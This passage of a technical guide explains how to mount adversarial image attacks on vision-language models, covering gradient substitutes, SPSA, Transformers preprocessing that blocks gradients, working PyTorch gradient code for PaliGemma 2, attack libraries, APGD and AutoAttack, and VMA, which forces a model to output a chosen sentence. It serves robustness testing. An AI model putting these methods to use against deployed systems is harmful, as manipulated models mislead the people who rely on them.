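One defence they tested, thermometer encoding, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. For level k, their stand-in is the amount by which the pixel value exceeds k/10, or zero if it doesn't. Its derivative is 1 for the six levels already passed and 0 for the four above. This is crude because it gives no gradient for the level at 0.7, the next to switch if the pixel gets brighter. The attack still reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, to 1% with ε = 0.015. The defence's designers had used a different attack, which left accuracy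 at 50% with twice that ε.

Using the real step in the forward pass matters a great deal. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in in both directions, the attack on thermometer encoding was many times less effective, and an attack on PixelDefend, which cleans images with a generative model, failed completely. BPDA often needs more iterations than an ordinary attack because each update is slightly wrong.

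Chen and colleagues could have used the same method when they tested Qwen2.5-VL. They would have computed the pixel values at every step of the search with the original image processor and used their rewritten one only for the derivatives. The mismatch between the two resizing filters would then have affected the search direction but not the loss.

The same approach works for JPEG compression, with real compression in the forward pass and the identity in the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues used this for JPEG and reduced colour depth. The identity doesn't account for JPEG erasing fine patterns, so part of each step goes into changes that compression removes.

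A failed attack is weaker evidence of robustness when the stand-in poorly approximates the step it replaces. Against Defense-GAN, which replaces an image with a similar one from a generative model, BPDA succeeded only 45% of the time. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) saves time and memory by treating a diffusion model that cleans images as the identity function, but acknowledges that this ignores the cleaning step's effect on the gradient.

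### What attacks on discrete tokenizers achieve

Quantisation absorbs small changes in h, so it might seem to protect a model. Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, found little sign of this. They attacked UniTok-MLLM, which combines the UniTok tokenizer with a 7-billion-parameter language model, in two ways. One attack maximises the distance between the clean and altered vectors h before quantisation, so it needs no substitute gradient. The other uses a loss on the answer and passes the gradient straight through the quantiser. Average accuracy on three sets of visual questions was:

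| Attack | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance before quantisation | 66.9% | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| Loss on the answer | 66.9% | 10.0% | 6.4% |

The gap somewhat overstates the advantage of the answer loss, because that attack combines three searches, two of which target the fixed answers "maybe" and "word". But the gap still shows that a biased gradient can find severe failures.

The number of changed codes is a poor measure of an attack's success. Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked FuseLIP, a model that matches images with text, with a perturbation limit of 4/255. Successful attacks changed about 127 of the 128 codes on average, and unsuccessful ones changed 125 or 126. Many of the new codes probably stand for vectors close to those of the codes they replaced.

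The attack was also weaker when it used a distance measured after quantisation. On the smaller FuseLIP model at 4/255, accuracy under this attack was 50.2%, compared with 37.8% when the distance was measured before quantisation. Bhagwatkar and colleagues say that the gradient is the same in both cases and that only the optimiser's choice of the best image differs. That can't be quite right, because a patch whose code hasn't changed adds nothing to the distance after quantisation and so contributes no gradient, while its movement already counts towards the distance before quantisation.

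The decoder of a discrete tokenizer can turn the altered codes back into a picture, which gives the tester a rough view of what the language model receives. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues matched a photograph's vectors to those of a target image, the decoded picture took on features of the target, but it still looked like the original when they aimed only for a wrong class label.

### Random steps and expectation over transformation

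Some systems resize, crop or add noise to an image at random before the model reads it. Each draw gives a valid gradient, but a perturbation that suits one draw may fail on the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) optimises the average loss over all draws. For a random transformation t, the gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients, so the tester can estimate it from k samples:

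∇ₓ E[L(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) Σᵢ ∇ₓ L(tᵢ(x))

Each PGD step now needs k forward and backward passes. With k = 10, the 300-step run on a 7-billion-parameter model that took about 13 seconds would take a little over two minutes. The sampling error is proportional to 1/√k, so halving it takes four times as many passes. As when averaging over several prompts, the tester should average the raw gradients and then take the sign. If a random step also lacks a derivative, the tester can combine EOT with BPDA.

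Athalye and colleagues found that k = 10 was enough against a defence that randomly switches off parts of the network. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 9% at ε = 0.015 and to 0% at ε = 0.031.

Another defence enlarged each 299-pixel image to a random size of up to 330 pixels and placed it at random in a 331-pixel frame, which allows 12,528 combinations of size and position. Its designers tested an attack over a small fixed set of these, reported 32.8% accuracy and called an attack over many more "computationally impossible". But an attack can sample combinations at each step instead of covering them all. Athalye and colleagues sampled from the full range and reduced accuracy to zero at ε = 0.031, counting an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

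That is a sensible standard, since the average loss can be low even when the attack fails on some draws. An image that fools the model on 90% of draws will fool it on all ten test draws only about 35% of the time. The test draws must also be new, because a search can overfit to the draws it used.

### Finite differences

A tester without gradient access can still estimate a gradient if the system returns a loss, or scores from which to compute one. The direct method changes one pixel value at a time. Let uᵢ be an image that is 1 at value i and 0 elsewhere, gᵢ the gradient entry for that value and c a small number. A Taylor expansion gives

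L(x ± c·uᵢ) = L(x) ± c·gᵢ + (c²/2)·Lᵢᵢ ± …

where Lᵢᵢ is the second derivative. Subtracting the minus version from the plus version cancels L(x) and the c² term, so

gᵢ ≈ [ L(x + c·uᵢ) − L(x − c·uᵢ) ] / 2c

with an error proportional to c². A one-sided difference, [L(x + c·uᵢ) − L(x)] / c, needs only one new query per value because L(x) is shared, but its error is proportional to c.

A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so computing one gradient takes 150,529 queries with one-sided differences or 301,056 with two-sided ones. If a forward pass takes 0.02 seconds, the two-sided version takes about 1.7 hours. Backpropagation gives the same gradient in about 0.04 seconds.

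Finite differences don't solve the problem of discrete tokens either. If c is too small to switch any code, the two losses are identical and the estimate is zero.

### SPSA

Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) changes every pixel value at once. The tester draws a vector v whose entries are +1 or −1 at random and makes two queries:

ĝᵢ = vᵢ · [ L(x + c·v) − L(x − c·v) ] / 2c

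For small c, the fraction is roughly the sum of gⱼvⱼ over all values j. Multiplying by vᵢ gives

ĝᵢ ≈ gᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} gⱼ vⱼ vᵢ

The products vⱼvᵢ average to zero over many draws, so the estimate is right on average. In any single draw, though, the other 150,527 terms are noise. If all gradient entries have the same magnitude, the typical noise is √150,527, or 388, times as large as the entry itself. Averaging n draws divides the noise by √n:

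| Method | Queries | Noise relative to each true entry |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided differences | 150,529 | none |
| Two-sided differences | 301,056 | none |
| SPSA, 1 pair | 2 | 388 |
| SPSA, 16 pairs | 32 | 97 |
| SPSA, 150,527 pairs | 301,054 | 1 |

SPSA therefore needs many evaluations to estimate a gradient accurately. With one pair, it compares a random direction with its opposite and moves in the better one. This is still useful because a search can take many rough steps in the time finite differences need for a single accurate one.

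SPSA can also work where the true derivative is zero or useless, because it measures how the loss responds to changes of finite size, which can switch codes. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) used gradient-free attacks to test defences of this kind, and reduced PixelDefend's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 75% to below 10% at a budget of 8 brightness levels. Athalye and colleagues reached 9% with BPDA at about the same budget. Both results are more credible because such different methods agree.

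### SPSA and PGD on the same models

In *Can Quantum Layers offer Performance and Security Advantages in Vision-Language Models?*, Syfullah and Khalil (2026) ran both kinds of attack on a small version of LLaVA-OneVision. They compared the ordinary model with 32 variants that contained simulated quantum circuits. The models judged whether a statement about a picture was true or false, and the attacks used 40 examples with a budget of 4/255.

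SPSA made up to 100 updates with 16 pairs each, or 3,200 queries per image. PGD had five random starts of 100 steps. The ordinary model's results were:

| Attack | Accuracy | Correct answers lost, out of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5% | – |
| SPSA | 65.0% | 3 |
| FGSM | 50.0% | 9 |
| PGD | 0% | 29 |

A single gradient step lowered scores more than 3,200 queries did. PGD reduced all 33 models' scores to zero, so the quantum circuits gave no protection. A tester using only SPSA could have concluded that the circuits helped, because one quantum variant's score fell only from 72.5% to 70.0%.

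This is unsurprising given the noise calculation. Suppose the image has 150,528 values, all gradient entries have the same magnitude and the gradient stays constant. Even if the search combined all 1,600 pairs perfectly, it would get the sign right for only about 54% of the values. Under the linear estimate, the loss would then rise only about 8% as much as it would with the correct signs.

The sample is small, and Syfullah and Khalil say their checks for misleading gradients were inconclusive for 29 of the 33 models. That limits what we can conclude from their failed attacks, but PGD's successes are still valid because it found the adversarial images.

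SPSA comes much closer to PGD with more queries and smaller images. In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019), SPSA with a batch size of 8,192 and 40 steps left a CIFAR-10 classifier with 64.9% accuracy, compared with 61.1% for PGD. CIFAR-10 images have only 3,072 values, so the batch size was larger than the number of gradient values to estimate.

Even SPSA needs numerical scores. If a service returns only text, most small changes leave the answer the same, and the estimated gradient is again zero. Syfullah and Khalil also tried HopSkipJump, an attack that uses only the predicted label. It didn't change any of the ordinary model's 29 correct answers, though they warn that some of the attack's searches failed to start and that it was limited to few queries.

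## What open libraries support, and where they block gradients

In most open VLMs, every step from pixels to logits has a derivative, so testers can compute the gradient directly instead of estimating it. Many still get no gradient because the software discards it. PyTorch's autograd records each operation on a tensor during the forward pass, then works backwards through the record to compute gradients. If a step between the image and the loss runs outside PyTorch, or with recording switched off, nothing before that step receives a gradient.

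### Two backends for image processing

Version 5 of Transformers has two backends for its image processors. According to Hugging Face's *Image processors*, the default uses torchvision, PyTorch's image library, and works on tensors on a CPU or GPU. The other uses Pillow (PIL) and NumPy arrays, and runs only on the CPU. All models support the torchvision backend, but only older models have the PIL one, which is useful for reproducing their original outputs exactly.

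A script that doesn't name a backend can use different ones on two computers, because Transformers generally picks torchvision if it is installed and PIL otherwise. A tester should print the processor's `backend` attribute before relying on a gradient.

The PIL backend cannot pass a gradient, because autograd records operations on tensors and not on NumPy arrays. Hugging Face's *image_transforms.py* (2022), an early version of the library's resizing code, converts the tensor to a NumPy array, casts the values to 8-bit integers, builds a PIL image, resizes it with PIL and converts the result back to NumPy. The first conversion to NumPy breaks autograd's record, and the cast alone would also break it, since integer tensors cannot carry gradients in PyTorch.

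PyTorch raises an error when code tries to convert a tensor that requires a gradient to NumPy. Calling `detach()` first, the fix given in the error message, prevents the error but also stops gradients from flowing back through the conversion to the image.

The 2022 code could also ruin the image without raising an error. It multiplied pixel values by 255 only if the first value was an instance of Python's `float`. NumPy's 64-bit floats are, but its 32-bit floats aren't, and PyTorch uses 32-bit floats by default. A 32-bit image with values from 0 to 1 was therefore cast to 8-bit integers without being scaled, which turned every value below 1 into 0 and left the image almost black.

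*Normalize floating point cast*, a later fix to Transformers, describes a related fault. With rescaling turned off, PIL's resizing still produced 8-bit integers, and the code cast the mean and standard deviation to that type. A standard deviation of 0.27 became 0, so dividing by it could fill the image with infinities and undefined values. These faults can still affect anyone who reruns old attack code with the version of Transformers it was written for.

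### Does the torchvision backend keep the gradient?

Gradients should pass through Hugging Face's tensor-based image-processing backend if the input is a floating-point tensor. Hugging Face describes the backend's steps as channel reordering, resizing, cropping, rescaling, normalising and padding, all on tensors, and PyTorch can differentiate each of them. But Hugging Face doesn't guarantee this behaviour in its documentation, so a future release could block gradients.

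The input has to be a floating-point tensor from the start. The code in PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.transforms.functional* converts a PIL image to a tensor through a NumPy copy, which has no gradient link to anything earlier. PyTorch's normalising function rejects integer tensors, so the processor has to convert an 8-bit tensor to floating point first, and the gradient stops at that conversion.

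Processors that cut an image into tiles or patches can replace the shared preprocessing function with their own, so a result for one model doesn't carry over to the next. A short test settles the matter for a given model and version:

```python
ip = processor.image_processor
photo = (255 * torch.rand(3, 448, 448)).requires_grad_()
pixels = ip(photo, return_tensors="pt")["pixel_values"]
print(ip.backend, pixels.requires_grad)
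```

If the last value is `False`, or the call stops with an error about NumPy, the processor has cut the gradient. `True` means that at least one path from the photograph survives, but others may be cut. Chen and colleagues rewrote Qwen2.5-VL's processor because of its NumPy conversion. With version 5, the default backend is worth testing this way before rewriting the processor.

Updates can also change the derivative. Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reports that version 5.21.0, released on 26 October 2026, made image processors blend transparent PNG images with white instead of exposing black pixels. For a processor that used to discard opacity, this changes the derivative at a transparent pixel from 1 to the pixel's opacity. Two more versions came out three days later, so test results should state the exact version.

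### The Lanczos exception

Four older models, Chameleon, Flava, Idefics3 and SmolVLM, resize images with the Lanczos filter, which uses more neighbouring pixels than bicubic does. Torchvision couldn't apply this filter to tensors before version 0.27, so with earlier versions Transformers uses PIL for these models by default. A tester who forces the torchvision backend with those versions gets bicubic resizing instead, which passes a gradient but gives the model slightly different pixels.

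With BPDA, the tester runs the PIL processor in the forward pass to get the right pixels, and takes the derivative from the bicubic version to get a usable gradient. The Lanczos filter is also a weighted sum, so the tester could instead write its weights as two matrices and get the exact derivative.

Newer versions of torchvision support Lanczos for tensors, and Transformers then uses torchvision for these models too. Hugging Face's API reference lists this support from version 0.27 onward, but its user guide lists it only for versions after 0.27. Tensor support doesn't guarantee a backward pass, so the short test above is still necessary. For Chameleon, the test covers only the first obstacle, because the model's tokenizer then converts the image to discrete codes.

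### Three ways into the model

Testers with a differentiable version of the preprocessing can skip the image processor during the search and call the model directly. The *LLaVa* reference page in Hugging Face's Transformers documentation describes three entry points.

The most direct input for computing image gradients is `pixel_values`. The tester passes the image array and the text's token ids, and the model returns logits. If the tester also passes `labels`, the model returns a cross-entropy loss. The loss excludes positions labelled −100, so the tester labels the prompt and image placeholders with −100 and the answer with its token ids. If the prompt is left unmasked, part of the perturbation goes toward changing the probability of the user's question.

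For a one-word answer, only the logits at the last position matter, and the `logits_to_keep` option can restrict the output to them. With a 600-token sequence and Qwen2.5-VL's vocabulary of 152,064 entries, this reduces the size of the 32-bit logits from 365 MB to 0.6 MB.

The second entry point, `get_image_features`, runs only the vision encoder and the projector, which is what an embedding loss needs. By default it reads the same encoder layer that LLaVA's language model uses. It returns an object with several confusingly named fields. In recent versions the projected image tokens are in `pooler_output`, which the documentation describes generically as a processed classification token. The array's shape shows which features it holds. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the projected tokens are 576 vectors of 4,096 numbers, while the encoder's own output is 577 vectors of 1,024.

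The third, `inputs_embeds`, takes vectors in place of token ids. It suits tests that perturb image tokens directly and lets a tester compute gradients with respect to the prompt's embeddings.

### Passing pixels and embeddings together

Some attacks need gradients for both the pixels and the prompt embeddings in the same pass, as when Luo and colleagues adjusted the prompt's embeddings to counteract the image. Earlier versions of LLaVA in Transformers raised an error if the caller supplied both `pixel_values` and `inputs_embeds`.

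The current code appears to accept embeddings alongside an image, although Hugging Face doesn't say so outright. The helper `get_placeholder_mask` can find the image positions from either token ids or embeddings, and the embedding option would have little purpose if the model didn't accept both inputs together. When given embeddings, the helper looks for vectors equal to the placeholder's own embedding. If the tester has added noise to the whole sequence, no vectors match, and the helper raises an error because the number of placeholders differs from the number of image vectors. Perturbing only the text positions avoids this error.

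In older versions, the tester can do the merging manually by looking up the text embeddings, computing the image tokens with `get_image_features`, writing them into the placeholder positions with `masked_scatter`, and passing only the result to the model. PyTorch can differentiate all of these operations, so the gradient reaches both the pixels and the text embeddings.

Manual merging works well for LLaVA but can go wrong with other models. Qwen3-VL also adds image features inside the first three layers of its language model, and passing only merged embeddings leaves those features out. Qwen2.5-VL computes two-dimensional positions for its image tokens from the token ids, so a tester who doesn't pass the ids has to supply the positions. If either input is missing, the model still produces an answer but computes a different function. The tester can detect this by running an unaltered image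 through both the manual merge and an ordinary call and comparing the logits.

### Code that switches recording off

Much published model code exists to run models and not to differentiate them, so it saves memory by turning autograd off. The result may be an error or a missing gradient:

| What the tester sees | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Error: the loss does not require a gradient | The forward pass ran under `no_grad`, or nothing marked the image as requiring a gradient | Remove `no_grad`; call `requires_grad_()` on the image |
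| Error about inference tensors | Part of the computation ran under `inference_mode` | Rerun that part in normal mode |
| `backward()` works but `image.grad` is `None` | The code detached the image features, or the image is not a leaf tensor | Find the break; create the image tensor last |
| The gradient grows at every step | PyTorch adds each new gradient to the old one | Clear `image.grad` between steps |
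| The gradient is exactly zero | A quantiser, rounding, clipping, or underflow in 16-bit arithmetic | Use a substitute gradient, or scale up the loss |

Multiplying the loss by 1,024 before the backward pass can keep small gradients from rounding to zero in float16 without changing their signs.

The original LLaVA code release blocks gradients to the image in a way that is easy to miss. A `no_grad` decorator on the forward function of its vision tower, the wrapper around the CLIP encoder, stops PyTorch from recording operations there. This didn't affect LLaVA's own training, which kept the encoder frozen. But a tester who backpropagates a text loss through this code gets no gradients for the pixels, only for the projector and language model if their weights are trainable. Deleting the decorator or using the Transformers version of the model fixes this.

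Official examples contain the same pattern. PyTorch's *plot scripted tensor transforms* combines image preprocessing and a classifier in a single module, but runs the preprocessing under `no_grad`. A tester who copies the module has to remove that line first to get gradients for the input image.

In Transformers, `generate()` also runs under `no_grad`. Re-enabling gradient tracking would not help much because token selection is discrete, so the search for an adversarial image needs to use the ordinary forward pass.

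Caching is harder to spot. Many programs compute the image features once and reuse them for several questions, or keep the language model's intermediate results for the image tokens between calls. An attack changes the image at every step, so the cached values come from an old image and pass no gradient to the new one. If gradients still reach the pixels through another path, the attack can run without an error.

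By contrast, calling `eval()` and freezing the weights with `requires_grad_(False)` both leave the image gradient intact, despite their names. `eval()` turns off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, but it doesn't turn off autograd. Freezing the weights also saves memory. However, Transformers uses gradient checkpointing, which saves memory by recomputing activations, only in training mode, so `eval()` silently disables it. For most VLMs, using training mode with every dropout rate set to zero restores it.

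### Leaf tensors

A leaf tensor is one that did not come from a recorded operation. After a backward pass, PyTorch fills in `.grad` only for leaf tensors, unless the tester calls `retain_grad()` on another one. The order of two calls can affect whether the gradient appears. In `x.requires_grad_().to("cuda")`, copying to the GPU is a recorded operation, so the result is not a leaf. Calling `x.to("cuda").requires_grad_()` instead makes the GPU copy a leaf.

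In the Hugging Face forum post *Gradient through image processor*, a user working with ResNet-18, a small image classifier, reports getting a gradient at the processor's output but seeing PyTorch's non-leaf message when reading `image.grad`. The user asks whether gradients can flow through the processor at all.

The message doesn't help with that question, because it only concerns how the user created the image tensor. The gradient at the processor's output is better evidence. If the output had still been connected to the photograph, it wouldn't have been a leaf tensor, and PyTorch wouldn't have kept its gradient by default. So unless the user had called `retain_grad()` on the output, the processor had returned a new tensor with no link to the photograph. In that case, calling `retain_grad()` on the image would have removed the message but left `image.grad` empty.

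### Quantised weights and attention kernels

Testers often load large models with quantised weights, which use 8 or 4 bits each instead of 16. Quantisation doesn't necessarily block image gradients. Many people fine-tune quantised models by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights, while the quantised weights stay fixed. To reach an adapter in an early layer, the backward pass needs the derivative of each later layer's output with respect to its input, and an image gradient needs the same derivatives. A quantisation method that supports adapter training is therefore likely to support image gradients too. The bitsandbytes library supports both.

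Support for 8-bit floating-point (FP8) weights is newer. According to Releasebot, Transformers 5.22.0, released on 29 October 2026, added backward passes to its FP8 matrix multiplications. It also cut peak memory for the backward pass from about 28.9 to 2.8 GiB at 8,000 tokens in a mixture-of-experts layer, which sends each token through only a few of many subnetworks. Version 5.21.0 had already fixed gradients on some PyTorch versions for mixture-of-experts models with subnetworks spread over several GPUs.

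Some quantised layers also round the activations, and their backward pass ignores the rounding. The resulting gradient is a straight-through estimate, which a finite difference with a very small step may not match. The tester should also compute the gradient with the weights the model will run with, because a perturbation found on the 16-bit model may fail on its 4-bit version, particularly if it only just succeeded.

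Attention kernels, the optimised GPU routines for the attention layers, rarely block gradients. The two fast options that Hugging Face lists for LLaVA, FlashAttention and PyTorch's SDPA, both have backward passes. But neither returns the attention weights, so a loss on those weights, such as the one in VIP, needs the slower "eager" implementation. Kernels written only for serving models often have no backward pass.

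vLLM belongs in this last category. It runs models in PyTorch's inference mode and returns text and, on request, log-probabilities, but its interface offers no gradients. Its log-probabilities can feed SPSA or finite differences, at the cost in queries that these methods carry. If the same weights are available in Transformers, computing the gradient there and using vLLM only for the final check is far cheaper.

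### Computing and checking one gradient

The script below computes the gradient of the loss for the answer "cat" on PaliGemma 2, then compares it with a finite difference. The photograph must already be 224 × 224 pixels, so the only preprocessing is scaling and normalising.

```python
import torch
from PIL import Image
from torchvision.transforms.functional import pil_to_tensor
from transformers import AutoProcessor, PaliGemmaForConditionalGeneration

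torch.backends.cudnn.allow_tf32 = False    # full 32-bit convolutions
torch.backends.cuda.matmul.allow_tf32 = False

name = "google/paligemma2-3b-mix-224"
processor = AutoProcessor.from_pretrained(name)
model = PaliGemmaForConditionalGeneration.from_pretrained(
    name, dtype=torch.float32, attn_implementation="eager"
).to("cuda").eval()
model.requires_grad_(False)                # weights stay fixed

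photo = Image.open("cat_224.png").convert("RGB")
batch = processor(images=photo, text="answer en What animal is this?",
                  return_tensors="pt").to("cuda")
reference = batch.pop("pixel_values")      # the official preprocessing

ids = processor.tokenizer.encode("cat", add_special_tokens=False)
assert len(ids) == 1                       # the answer must be one token

# Values from 0 to 1. requires_grad_() comes last, so x is a leaf.
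x = (pil_to_tensor(photo).float() / 255)[None].to("cuda").requires_grad_()

def to_pixels(x):
    return (x - 0.5) / 0.5                 # PaliGemma's mean and deviation

def loss_fn(x):
    out = model(**batch, pixel_values=to_pixels(x), use_cache=False)
    return -out.logits[0, -1].log_softmax(-1)[ids[0]]

assert torch.allclose(to_pixels(x), reference, atol=1e-4)
(grad,) = torch.autograd.grad(loss_fn(x), x)

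d, c = grad.sign(), 1e-4                   # direction and step size
predicted = (grad * d).sum()
with torch.no_grad():
    measured = (loss_fn(x + c * d) - loss_fn(x - c * d)) / (2 * c)
print(predicted.item(), measured.item())
```

The processor adds the image placeholders to the text and may log a warning when it does. The weights alone take about 12 GB in 32-bit precision.

The two printed numbers should agree to within a few percent. Both are the slope of the loss when every pixel value moves in the direction of its gradient's sign. With the illustrative mean gradient of 0.001 used for FGSM, the slope would be about 150, and the two losses would differ by 0.03. A random direction would give a typical slope of 0.39 and a difference of 0.00008, which rounding errors in a large network could easily hide.

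Curvature distorts the measurement if the step size c is too large, and rounding error distorts it if c is too small. Repeating the check at c/2 and 2c helps distinguish these two errors.

The first two settings matter because the vision encoder's first layer is a convolution, and PyTorch by default lets the GPU run convolutions in TF32, a lower-precision format. TF32 keeps only ten binary digits after the leading one, so neighbouring values between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.0005 apart. The test changes normalised values by 0.0002, so rounding would erase many of the changes and enlarge others.

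Agreement shows that autograd has differentiated this function correctly. The check would reveal a detached path, because the measured loss includes that path's effect while the gradient doesn't. It doesn't test whether the function matches the official processor, so the script compares the pixel arrays first. Once both checks pass, the tester can reload the model in 16-bit precision for speed and count how many gradient signs stay the same.

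### Attack libraries

Once the gradient is right, a PGD loop takes about ten more lines. Existing libraries save little typing, but they provide tested update rules and an independent check on the tester's own loop. Most of their image attacks expect a classifier, a function that takes a batch of images and returns one row of logits for each. A VLM with a fixed question and a one-token answer fits this description if every token in the vocabulary counts as a class:

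```python
class AnswerLogits(torch.nn.Module):
    def __init__(self, model, batch):
        super().__init__()
        self.model, self.batch = model, batch

    def forward(self, x):                  # N x 3 x 224 x 224, from 0 to 1
        text = {k: v.expand(len(x), -1) for k, v in self.batch.items()}
        out = self.model(**text, pixel_values=(x - 0.5) / 0.5,
                         use_cache=False)
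        return out.logits[:, -1]
```

The wrapper normalises the image itself, so the library's budget and limits apply on the 0-to-1 scale. The label for "cat" is its token id. The libraries differ in what else they need:

| Library | What the tester passes in | What to watch for with a VLM |
|---|---|---|
| Foolbox | The wrapper inside a `PyTorchModel`, with the pixel range | Normalising twice, because Foolbox can also do it |
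| ART (Adversarial Robustness Toolbox) | A `PyTorchClassifier` with a loss, an input shape and the number of classes | Images go in and out as NumPy arrays; this is harmless, since ART computes gradients internally |
| CleverHans | A function from images to logits | The pixel limits are optional and have to be set |
| torchattacks | A PyTorch module and images from 0 to 1 | It needs to know if the images are already normalised |
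| AutoAttack | A function from images to logits, and images from 0 to 1 | The standard version needs at least ten classes |
| Captum | Any function with a differentiable output | Its saliency method returns absolute values by default |

Captum is mainly a library for explaining predictions, although it also includes FGSM and PGD. By default, its saliency method returns the absolute value of the gradient, which suits a heat map but removes the sign that FGSM needs. Setting `abs=False` keeps the sign.

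The standard version of AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, two of which target the nine most likely wrong classes. These two work when the whole vocabulary serves as the classes, but fail if the tester reduces the traffic-light question to two logits, "stop" and "go", because that leaves only one wrong class.

When each token is a class, these libraries also count a change from "cat" to "kitten" as a successful untargeted attack, so the tester has to read the generated answers.

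For a longer answer, the wrapper can return two logits, s and ln(1 − eˢ), where s is the log-probability of the whole target answer under teacher forcing, or the negative of the summed loss. Softmax turns these into the probabilities of the target answer and of everything else, so the library's cross-entropy for the first class equals the summed loss. For "A teapot.", with a probability of 0.045, the logits are −3.1 and −0.05. The library then reports success in a targeted attack only when the target's probability exceeds one half, which guarantees that greedy decoding reproduces the target. This works for PGD in any of the libraries that accept a custom model, but not for standard AutoAttack, because there are only two classes.

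Maintenance is uneven. ART and Captum both had releases in 2025, while Foolbox 3.3.4 dates from 2024, torchattacks 3.5.1 from 2023 and CleverHans 4.0 from 2021. AutoAttack is research code that users install from its repository. PGD hasn't changed, so an old implementation can still be correct, but it may not install alongside the versions of PyTorch and NumPy that a recent VLM requires. In that case, copying the file that contains the attack is usually easier than repairing the package.

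## Making the attack strong enough to trust the result

A failed attack is weak evidence that a model is robust, because a stronger attack may succeed. Syfullah and Khalil's small LLaVA-OneVision model, for example, kept 65% accuracy under SPSA but fell to 0% under PGD.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 machine-learning conference, all of which were said to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on effects that made gradients less useful without removing the harmful perturbations. New attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partly.

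### Step size, number of steps and restarts

A PGD search must be able to reach the edge of its budget. Fifty steps of 0.1 brightness levels can move a value by at most 5 levels, so a test with a nominal budget of 8 has an effective budget of 5. Very large steps make the search too coarse. If the step equals the budget, a search that starts from the original image can only put each value at its lower limit, its original level or its upper limit.

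*Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) shows how much the step size can matter. Its attack, VMA, is designed to make a VLM write an exact sentence. On the VLM Phi-3, it succeeded in 10% of cases with a learning rate (the step size) of 0.001, 46% with 0.01 and 91% with 0.3. A tester who tried only 0.001 would have thought Phi-3 was robust.

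No single number of steps suits every model. The tester can plot the loss at each step, then repeat the test with twice as many steps. If accuracy falls further, the shorter run stopped too early.

PGD can also get stuck at a local maximum, where every small step lowers the loss even though a much better perturbation exists elsewhere. Random restarts address this by running the search from several random points within the budget. An image counts as robust only if every run fails. If each run had an independent 20% chance of success, at least one of ten runs would succeed 89% of the time. In practice, runs on the same image tend to succeed or fail together, so the gain is usually smaller.

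### Momentum and the APGD step rule

Plain PGD uses only the current gradient, so it can zigzag between two directions without getting far. Momentum adds up gradients from earlier steps, which cancels the zigzag and keeps the common direction. In the momentum version of iterative FGSM (MI-FGSM), with gradient gᵗ at step t, the update is

mᵗ⁺¹ = μ·mᵗ + gᵗ / ‖gᵗ‖₁, xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(mᵗ⁺¹) )

Dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute values stops a single steep step from dominating the total. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) uses μ = 1, which gives every past step the same weight. A smaller μ gives older gradients less weight.

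Auto-PGD, or APGD, combines momentum with a step size that adjusts itself. Croce and Hein introduced it in 2020 in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. With step size η, each update has two parts:

z = Π( xᵗ + η · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ)) )

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + 0.75·(z − xᵗ) + 0.25·(xᵗ − xᵗ⁻¹) )

The first line is an ordinary PGD step. The second moves three quarters of the way to that step's result and adds a quarter of the previous movement.

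The step size starts at 2ε, enough to cross the whole budget at once. In a 100-step run, APGD reviews it after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves η if either of these holds:

- the loss rose in fewer than 75% of the steps since the last review
- the last review left η unchanged, and the best loss so far hasn't improved since then.

After halving the step size η, the search returns to the best image it has found. With ε = 8 brightness levels, η starts at 16 levels and can shrink to 0.06. The search explores widely at first and refines later, and the tester only has to choose the number of steps.

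### Ensembles in the manner of AutoAttack

One attack can succeed on images where another fails. If one attack succeeds on 60 of 100 images, another succeeds on 55, and 40 images are in both groups, then together they succeed on 75. Robust accuracy is therefore at most 25%, but testing with only the stronger attack would have given an estimate of 40%.

AutoAttack, from the same paper by Croce and Hein, applies this idea with four attacks. Each runs only on the images that have survived so far:

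- APGD with cross-entropy
- APGD with a targeted loss based on differences between logits
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label
- Square Attack, which changes random square regions, keeps the changes that help and uses no gradient.

Square Attack is there partly as a safeguard, because misleading gradients cannot affect it. The logit-based loss is called the difference of logits ratio (DLR). In its untargeted form, with ℓ₍₁₎ and ℓ₍₃₎ for the largest and third-largest logits, it is

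DLR = −( ℓ(y) − max over v ≠ y of ℓ(v) ) / ( ℓ₍₁₎ − ℓ₍₃₎ )

The numerator is the logit margin, and dividing by the denominator removes the effect of scale. For logits of 10, 8 and 5, with the right answer first, the DLR is −0.4. If a defence multiplies all its logits by 10, the DLR is still −0.4, but the cross-entropy gradient for the right answer's logit shrinks from 0.12 to about 0.000000002. Such a defence could defeat an attack that uses cross-entropy without making the model harder to fool.

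The full ensemble is slow to run on a VLM. For the 7-billion-parameter model in the earlier estimate, the standard settings would take roughly three minutes for an image that survives all four attacks, or about two days for 1,000 such images. Researchers therefore often run only part of the ensemble and still call it AutoAttack. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses "AutoAttack" to mean two versions of APGD. Vashagh and Razavi-Far use the standard protocol on two datasets but a simple 20-step iterative mode on a third. Neither shortcut is wrong, but both lack the safeguard of a gradient-free search.

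### VMA: momentum without clipping

AutoAttack's losses suit a single label. VMA's target is a whole sentence, so its loss covers every token in it. Wang, Wang and colleagues say that PGD failed at this task on LLaVA, but give no success rate. VMA changes PGD in two ways.

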